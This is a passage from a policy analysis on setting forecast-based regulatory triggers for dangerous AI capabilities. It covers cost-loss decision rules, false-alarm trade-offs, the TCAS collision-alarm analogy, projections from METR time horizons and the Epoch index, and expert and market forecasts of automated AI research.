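Except at a firing probability of 50%, less certain forecasts make the rule fire earlier. With the median fixed at 24 months, the chance of a crossing within a year is 1% for the most confident forecaster in the table and 22% for the least confident. This partly answers the objection that nobody can forecast AI. If forecasters are honest about how little they know, and a miss is much worse than a false alarm, their uncertainty is a reason to act sooner. Critics could reply that a rule that fires three years ahead is in effect a permanent restriction. That complaint is fair if the rule triggers a pause, but much weaker if it triggers an audit.

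A rule that acts when the median is under a year away has the opposite problem of ignoring the spread completely. It is right only for someone whose cost of acting is half the avoidable loss. Weather forecasting offers some evidence that ignoring the spread can waste useful information. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) compared two kinds of forecast of rain over Europe in summer 2014. For users with very low or very high cost-loss ratios, a single yes-or-no forecast was no better than knowing how often it usually rains. Probabilities from many runs of a weather model were useful to a much wider range of users.

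### Disputed losses

People who share a forecast but disagree about AI risk will choose very different values of p. Suppose a year of the safety measure costs 1, a catastrophe would cost 200, and the measure would halve the chance of catastrophe. If reaching the critical capability without the measure carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the avoidable loss is 200 × 10% × ½, or 10, so p is 1/10, or 10%. If that chance is 75%, p falls to 1.3%, and if it is 5%, p rises to 20%.

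Some people would also put the loss from a catastrophe far above 200, particularly if it included human extinction. As that number grows, p approaches zero and the rule fires permanently. The two sides can't settle this disagreement with the cost-loss rule, but they have to state their assumptions to use it, and a legislature can then vote on p directly.

The rule also minimises the average loss, which may be the wrong aim for a disaster that can happen only once. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considered a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of one tenth. A forecaster who wants to minimise the average loss should warn on 8% of the days when nothing happens, but one who wants to limit unusually large losses should warn on 23% of them. A government that cares most about avoiding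 the worst outcome should therefore set p below C/L.

A measure can also do harm. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, forcing companies to move computing power away from capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the companies would spend more months running dangerous models. The avoidable loss is then negative, so no forecast justifies acting. A designer therefore needs some evidence that the measure works before choosing p.

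False alarms do further harm if people stop responding to warnings. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith added this effect to the cost-loss rule by assuming that fewer people act on warnings when the threshold is low. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the threshold, and all forecast probabilities are equally common. With a cost-loss ratio of one tenth, this raises the best threshold from 10% to about 59%. They note that a British early-warning service for severe weather used 60%.

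Copying that figure would be a mistake. Roulston and Smith assumed how compliance depends on the threshold, and said the real relationship is poorly understood. When they modelled rare events and people with little patience for false alarms, raising the threshold cut expected costs by less than 5%. A legal trigger can also compel companies to comply, although legislators may repeal it after a few expensive false alarms. Cheap first measures seem to protect against repeal better than a high p does.

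### Acting now or waiting for a better forecast

The basic cost-loss rule assumes a single decision, but a regulator can wait for the next forecast, and sometimes should. Jewson and colleagues extend the rule to an event organiser who can cancel cheaply on Thursday, or wait for a better forecast and pay more to cancel on Friday. The right choice depends on both the current probability of bad weather and how much the forecast is likely to change overnight.

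Suppose the probability that AI crosses the capability threshold within the horizon is 12%, acting now costs 1, and the avoidable loss is 10. In three months, new evidence will either raise the probability to 40%, which has a one in four chance of happening, or lower it to just under 3%. Acting later costs 1.5 because the work has to be rushed.

If late action still gives full protection, waiting and acting only on bad news has an expected cost of 0.58, compared with 1 for acting now. If late action avoids only half the loss, the expected cost of waiting rises to 1.08, and acting now is slightly better. Waiting is therefore valuable while H is longer than the time the safeguards need. Once H has shrunk to that time, each month of waiting adds a month without protection.

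Even for hurricanes, where forecasts improve reliably as the storm approaches, the gains from waiting appear modest. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, found that planning for future forecasts saved up to 8% compared with reapplying the basic rule at each update. AI forecasts may not improve as steadily.

Slow safeguards cause another problem for the basic rule. In the lognormal example, there is a 12% chance of a crossing within 12 months, including a 3% chance that it comes in the first eight, before the audits in the budget are ready. Acting now therefore helps in only 9% of cases, which is below the 10% threshold. If the audits took 11 months, it would help in less than 3%. A regulator with slow safeguards that applied the rule mechanically would wait longer, when it should act sooner.

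The solution is to compare acting now with acting next month. If the regulator waits, it loses protection against a crossing in the ninth month. The chance of such a crossing is nearly 2%, so the expected loss is about 0.18. Waiting saves one month's cost, which is 0.08 if the cost of 1 covers a year. The expected loss is larger than the saving, so the regulator should act now.

Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much risk acting too early adds. In the basic version, a 12-month pause that moves research computing power to safety works best at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is about nine months in, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at the start. In the basic version, a pause that begins after about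 month 17 increases the risk, because the laboratory is by then running a very dangerous model while it waits.

### Reducing false alarms by preparing faster

Longer horizons mean more false alarms. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* estimates the trade-off for Atlantic hurricanes, using a model based on the tracks of past storms. Given how long evacuations usually take, officials who want at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of evacuations will be unnecessary, and over 90% in some places.

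Officials can improve this trade-off without better forecasts by learning to evacuate faster. The same paper estimates that cutting the time needed to evacuate major population centres from 72 hours to 48 would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) found that in some regions each six-hour reduction could lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

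The same applies to AI. With p at 10% and a log standard deviation of 0.6, a 12-month rule fires when the median is 26 months away. If the government can get its safeguards ready in half the time, a six-month rule is enough. That rule fires when the median is 13 months away, so nobody has to bear the burden of the measure for about another year.

Officials can remove some delays in advance by drafting legal orders, choosing auditors and testing the monitoring equipment. IFP recommends that the US use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. These preparations cost much less than a pause and remain useful even if the forecast is wrong.

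### TCAS, an alarm based on time to collision

Airliners already carry an alarm that measures danger in time. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, tracks nearby aircraft and estimates how many seconds remain until they are closest. The guide to TCAS by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the FAA, calls this estimate tau:

tau = distance between the aircraft / closing speed

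The forecast trigger in the index example works the same way. The distance is the number of points left before the index reaches 100, the closing speed is the number of points gained each month, and the trigger fires when the distance divided by the closing speed falls to 12 months.

TCAS has two alerts. A traffic advisory tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The time limits increase with altitude, from 20 to 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and from 15 to 35 seconds for a resolution advisory. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, they are 40 and 25 seconds. The FAA explains that longer limits protect more airspace but can produce more unnecessary alerts.

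The 25 seconds cover both the pilots' response and the maneuver. TCAS allows pilots five seconds to respond, after which they should accelerate to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. From level flight, that moves the aircraft about 460 feet in the remaining 20 seconds. The target vertical separation at this altitude is 350 feet, which leaves some margin.

A time limit alone fails when two aircraft approach each other slowly. Twenty-five seconds corresponds to just over 4 nautical miles at a closing speed of 600 knots, but only 0.2 nautical miles (about 390 metres) at 30 knots. At that distance, a small turn could bring the aircraft together with almost no warning. TCAS therefore adds a minimum distance, 0.55 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at this altitude. Aircraft closer than this meet the distance test however slowly they are converging. TCAS makes a similar correction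 for height and normally sounds an alert only when both the distance and height tests are met.

Slow progress would cause the same problem for an AI trigger. If the index rises by only half a point a month, a 12-month rule does not fire until the index reaches 94. If a new training method then added 6 points at once, AI would reach the danger level with no time to respond. A backstop that fires at a fixed level, such as 88, serves the same purpose as the minimum distance.

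Avoiding false alarms was a large part of making TCAS work. Manufacturers' earlier collision alarms, from the late 1960s and early 1970s, worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would sound too often near busy airports and that crews would stop trusting them. Engineers later tuned TCAS on millions of simulated encounters. The FAA's safety studies indicate that it reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, even though it also causes a few.

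An AI trigger can't be tuned like that, because each critical capability has only one crossing date. But a regulator could run the trigger for a year before giving it legal force. The TCAS programme did something similar in 1982, when Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours with the display hidden from the pilots, while observers recorded when it would have sounded an alert. A trial year would show how often the AI trigger fires and how much its forecast jumps between updates, though not whether it would fire in time.

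## Projecting a date from capability trends

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on aircraft, can measure both the distance to another aircraft and its closing speed, but anyone projecting a date for dangerous AI has to choose what to measure, use past models to estimate how fast it is changing, and judge what level is dangerous. An error in any of these moves the projected date.

### The calculation

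The forecaster starts with a measure that rises as AI gets closer to the critical capability, and fits a trend to its past values. Many AI measures grow exponentially, which means they double at regular intervals. The forecaster then places the danger threshold on the same scale and solves for the time left:

time left = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current value)

If AI can do 10-hour tasks and the danger begins at 160-hour tasks, task length must double four more times, since log₂(160/10) = 4. With doubling times of 4, 6 and 8 months, AI would reach the threshold in 16, 24 and 32 months, respectively.

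Doublings may also get faster, which forecasters call superexponential growth. If the first takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, four doublings take 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + 4.37, or 20.6 months instead of 24. For a more distant threshold that requires twenty doublings, the total is 53 months instead of 120. The formula also implies infinitely many doublings within 60 months, so forecasters shouldn't extend it very far.

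The choice of threshold affects the projected date as much as a sizeable error in the trend does. With a 6-month doubling time, raising the threshold from 160 hours to 320 delays the projected date by six months. A doubling time of 7.5 months instead of 6, an error of 25%, would cause the same delay. A factor of two is a modest disagreement about a threshold that no AI has reached yet.

The last step is to turn the single date into a distribution. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the doubling time is between 4 and 9 months, with a median of 6, and an 80% chance that between 2 and 8 doublings remain, with a median of 4. If both are lognormal and the errors are independent, the time left is also lognormal, and its log standard deviation is

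√(0.32² + 0.54²) ≈ 0.63

where 0.32 comes from the doubling time and 0.54 from the number of doublings. The median is still 24 months, but the 80% range runs from 11 to 54 months and the chance of a crossing within 12 months is about 13%. If the forecaster knew exactly where the threshold was, that chance would be only 1%. A rule with a firing probability of 10% would therefore fire now only because nobody is sure where the danger begins.

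### METR's task time horizon

The best-known measure that forecasters extend in this way is METR's time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

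METR chose an exponential trend because it fit the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). It rejected a curve that levels off because it had seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in the early data would have produced very different ceilings.

The doubling time still depends on which years the forecaster includes. In January, METR (2026) put it at about 196 days for the whole period and 131 days for models since 2023. In November, METR published a new version of the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time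 is roughly 3.6 months.

The table applies the formula to a current value of 40 hours. It gives the months left, counting from November 2026, for three possible thresholds and the three doubling times.

| Danger threshold | Doublings left | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months (131 days) | Every 6.5 months (196 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
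| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 | 24 | 36 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 | 39 | 58 |

The choice of doubling time moves the projected date for crossing the one-year threshold by 16 months, and the choice of threshold moves the crossing date by 25 months at the latest doubling time. More data on past models will help estimate the doubling time but won't help much in choosing the threshold. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

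The trend seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest pace. One possible bias remains untested. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, the doubling time could be wrong too.

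The formula also treats every doubling of the time horizon as equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while models were moving through the easier range would overestimate how fast their time horizons grew afterward. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, which somewhat supports projections that start from long tasks.

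### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. When one test becomes too easy, harder ones can still separate the best models. The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators could monitor pacing with a similar index, ideally one that gives more weight to risky abilities and includes some private tests.

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis of the index found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported a record of 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Because the best score rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, a forecaster can estimate the years left by dividing the points remaining to the dangerous level by the yearly gain, as with the hypothetical index in the first section.

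Nobody has established what score would mean that AI can automate AI research. If it were 195, AI would need to gain 21 points on the current record of 174, which would take 18 months at the usual rate, until May 2028. If it were 209, AI would get there a year later. A single release can also move the projection noticeably, since the current record is 5 points above the previous one, or about four months of progress.

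A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score. People can at least argue about whether an AI that does year-long projects could run a research team, but a score of 195 has no meaning outside the index. A regulator who prefers the index would have to calibrate it against something more concrete, such as how much AI speeds up researchers.

### METR's projection for 2032

In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to forecast that automation more directly. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out time horizons altogether. It starts from effective compute, which is the computing power behind the best AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and converts this into f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The conversion uses an S-shaped curve:

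f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × ln(E / E½)))

where E is effective compute, E½ is the amount needed to automate half of the tasks, and v controls how quickly automation follows.

A rough calculation shows where 2032 comes from. If 1/v is 3, near the middle of Kwa's range, each 20-fold rise in effective compute is one step along the curve. Starting from 50% automation, five steps lead to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. Kwa assumes that algorithms improve fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and each step takes about 14 months. AI could do perhaps 37% of the tasks in January 2026, which is half a step short of 50%. Going from 37% to 99% takes roughly five steps, or six years.

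The full model also includes feedback. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating a share f of tasks multiplies the labour available for each remaining task by 1/(1 − f), which is a factor of 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. But better algorithms become harder to find, and Kwa assumes growth in staff and computing power slows after 2029. The median date for passing 99% automation is still in 2032.

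Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work, based the model's parameters on educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. The two parameters that matter most are how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra capability each step of automation needs. Kwa deliberately made several cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates the last fraction of the work. Kwa still concludes that any reasonable model will forecast superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

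99% automation is an awkward threshold for a trigger, because the remaining 1% of tasks might be trivial or the decisions that matter most. In the model, each remaining task already gets ten times as much labour at 90% automation, and a regulator might consider that dangerous enough.

### Adding feedback with the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the AI Futures Project's model for forecasting milestones from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost every mental task. The model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in Kwa's.

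In the model, AI takes over more of the coding, so researchers get more done. Their work raises effective compute, which produces AI that can take over still more coding. After the Automated Coder arrives, better research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, also becomes important in speeding up progress because it lets AI get more out of each experiment.

A simple extrapolation leaves out AI's effect on the pace of AI progress, unless that effect has already changed the trend. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away at the old pace. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the speed-up stays at that level, the wait is about 14 months. The wait is shorter if the speed-up keeps growing.

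The original model used METR's time horizon to set the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder, so it also required choosing a threshold. It had a parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, like the 10% in the earlier example. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the projected arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. By August 2026, the forecasters preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles and extend that trend to the level they expect of an Automated Coder. This measure is more directly related to the danger, but it often depends on engineers' own estimates of their productivity.

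Three months later, the team moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the team member who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

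Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic, which they took to imply that AI progress there was 1.7 times as fast as in the past. They then used several methods to project a date for the new milestone.

| Method | Projected Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
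| Extend the growing effect of each index point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods rely heavily on evidence about one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The February date is also fragile. Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model's probability of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%, so the runs that match it are unusual. When the team also required runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the projected date moved later.

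The revision would make a trigger fire much earlier. A rule that fires when the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher within 12 months reaches 50% would have fired around the end of 2027 on Kokotajlo's August forecast. On the November forecasts, it would fire by the end of December 2026, because the following 12 months cover all of 2027.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

These projections depend on whether AI has already made AI research much faster, and the evidence from late 2026 conflicts. The claims can be compared by how soon each implies the index would reach the hypothetical threshold of 195. That would take 18 months at the usual pace, or 18/m months if the pace were m times faster.

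The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used internal data, including Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the score had been rising by about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about how hard the tests are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

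At 1.9 times the usual pace, the 18 months shrink to 9.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 times, which would shorten the 18 months to between 6 and 14. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

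If the finding is right, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the overall pace of progress. That progress comes from both better algorithms and growth in training compute, so algorithms would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra's estimate for today is higher, at 10 times, because ideas have since become harder to find, but it is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

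In Kwa's model, ten times the labour corresponds to 90% automation. The rough calculation above doesn't reach 90% until early 2029, so if Cotra is right, Anthropic is more than two years ahead of it and the projected date of 2032 looks too late.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet prevented a twofold speed-up, but it could still become a bottleneck. The conclusion about automation matters more for a trigger whose critical capability is automated research.

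OpenAI's figures show fast improvement from a lower starting point. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, published November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the success rate follows an S-shaped curve through those two points, it reaches 90% around February 2028 and 99% in mid-2029. If it follows a straight line, it reaches 99% in February 2028. Two points aren't enough to tell which shape is right, and all these projections apply only to tasks of a few hours.

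In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies set targets partly to motivate people, so this is not a forecast, but OpenAI can see its own unreleased models. If March 2028 were treated as the median arrival date, a rule that fires when the probability of arrival within 12 months reaches 50% would fire in March 2027.

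In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. On this evidence, the projected crossing stays 18 months away.

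By late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements might refer to different periods or use different definitions of self-improvement. Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no measured speed, so forecasters have a reason to take acceleration more seriously but no new number to put in the formula.

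Independent benchmarks don't yet establish whether progress has sped up. IFP notes that Epoch AI's testing showed no recent speed-up as of August, while Anthropic's own testing showed a faster trend beginning with its Mythos models. November's record of 174 was above Epoch's earlier trend, but that is a short period for estimating a new slope.

A forecaster who can't decide between these accounts should keep both in the distribution instead of averaging them. If the usual pace and METR's 1.9-fold pace are equally likely, the average pace puts the crossing 12.4 months away, so a rule based on that date and a 12-month horizon doesn't fire. But the faster pace puts the crossing at 9.5 months, so the probability of a crossing within the horizon is about 50%. A rule based on the full distribution fires if its firing probability is set at or below that level. The weights should also allow for differences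 between companies, since slow progress at Google would not delay a crossing at Anthropic.

### Precise dates from poor measures

A benchmark can make fast progress look slow once models reach its ceiling. Suppose AI's true time horizon doubles every 4 months, from 4 hours to 8, 16, 32 and 64, but the longest task in the test takes 16 hours, so evaluators record 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these scores gives a doubling time of 8 months. If AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 1,024 hours, it will reach that level 16 months after the last test, but the fitted line projects 45 months. Retesting the models would give the same scores, so the estimate could look reliable.

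Good evaluators report wider ranges near the ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at the pace since 2023. Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

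METR's November update added much longer tasks, which deals with the ceiling for now, and tasks that require judgement, where AI did much worse. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Choosing a research direction is harder to train, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. A trend in checkable tasks could therefore continue and still give the wrong date for automated research.

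Tests on real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead the Epoch index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-based time horizons with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

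A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, using the benchmark value for a threshold defined by real work would make a forecast about 18 months too early. If the real-work horizon is also growing more slowly, as Naam argues, the error would be larger. The gap doesn't matter if the threshold is also defined by the benchmark horizon. For example, a forecaster might find that AI begins to double the speed of research when the benchmark horizon reaches a certain length, and could then project when it will reach that length without assuming that benchmark tasks resemble real ones.

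Averages across research tasks can mislead in the same way. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Full automation requires AI to do every necessary task, including the hardest, so a date projected from the average would probably be too early. A trigger for dangerous acceleration needs an earlier date than one for full automation, because METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that research can speed up a great deal while people still do the parts AI does badly.

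## Asking experts, forecasters, markets and AI systems for a date

A fitted trend extends one series of measurements. People and AI systems built for forecasting can also weigh other evidence, such as whether a shortage of computing power will hold back AI research. But their answers depend heavily on whom the regulator asks and how it words the question, so it has to settle both before collecting any forecasts.

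| What to specify | An example for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Resolution criteria | Three named judges find that AI can do all the work of a company's research team at similar cost, whether or not the company has released it |
| Horizon | The 12 months after each forecast |
| Participants | Fifteen people who serve for two years |
| Combining the answers | A formula published in advance |
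| Refreshing | Every month, and within a week of a major new model |

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 774 forecast when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level for every task by 2047 and for every occupation by 2116. Yet machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

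Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made them more cautious. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

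The question format also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the tasks milestone, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 with the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the survey gave both equal weight.

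Neither format included a question about the next 12 months, the period a trigger depends on. A regulator would have to estimate the probability for that period from a curve fitted to the answers. The pooled forecast gave the tasks milestone about a 10% chance within 4 years and a 50% chance within 24. A lognormal curve through those two points implies a 1% chance in the first year. A curve with the same chance every year passes almost exactly through the same points and implies 3%. The answers aren't enough to determine which curve is right, so a regulator should ask for the 12-month probability directly.

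### The June 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world affairs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they stay accurate over several years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's April and May forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster expected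 it in 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't lowers the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40%, and moves the year when their probability reaches 50% to around 2057.

The definition also makes the dates too late for a trigger. An unreleased system wouldn't count, however dangerous it was, and panelists were forecasting when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which might be well after it does. Questions about what a panel will conclude are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after critics pointed out that it had misreported the answers to one such question.

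People inside AI companies expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could by then do at least 80% of their own current work.

The panel's and the staff's dates differ partly because their milestones differ. Someone could expect AI to automate most of Anthropic's work by 2030 and the last of the professions in 2050 without contradicting themselves, but they would have to believe that automated AI research would take 20 years to produce AI that could do the remaining jobs. The AI Futures Project expects the later steps to take far less time.

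The experts' answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or less than 2% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts give a more than 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A trigger set to fire at a 10% chance in any one year would fire on the second forecast but not the first.

### Whom a trigger should listen to

AI researchers understand the technology, but as Grace and colleagues point out, they are not experts in forecasting it. Superforecasters are experts in forecasting but not in AI. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a famous set of hard mathematical questions) during the year, but AI had solved one by November.

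The June panel may have made the same mistake over a shorter period. The median expert expected the longest task time horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

Subject knowledge doesn't guarantee better forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts about AI and other global risks, made by 169 people in 2022, and found that domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

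Effort probably matters too. Panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the institute's first three surveys, which each covered several questions. A regulator who wants to rely on a panel should pay its members to spend days on one question.

Company staff know things that outsiders don't, including how well unreleased models perform. But the results of small internal surveys can change easily. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. With 16 respondents, one person changing their answer moves the result by about 6 percentage points. Employees also own shares in the companies that a trigger would restrict.

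It seems best to have company staff report what their models do and how much faster research has become, which an independent panel can then turn into a probability. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. A panel that had answered such questions in advance could update its forecast quickly when new test results arrived.

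### What a market price means

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to earn an average of 10 cents by buying it. Such purchases tend to push the price up towards the probability that traders collectively assign to the event.

Prediction-market contracts have fixed end dates, while a trigger's horizon moves forward every day. A contract on whether AI reaches the capability before January 2028 covers 12 months at the start of 2027 but only six by July. A regulator would therefore need a new contract every month or have to combine prices for several dates. For example, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The first two figures imply an 11% chance that it happens in 2027. If 2026 ends without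 the event, the implied chance for the next 12 months rises to 11/85, or 13%, because the 15% chance of an earlier date has been ruled out.

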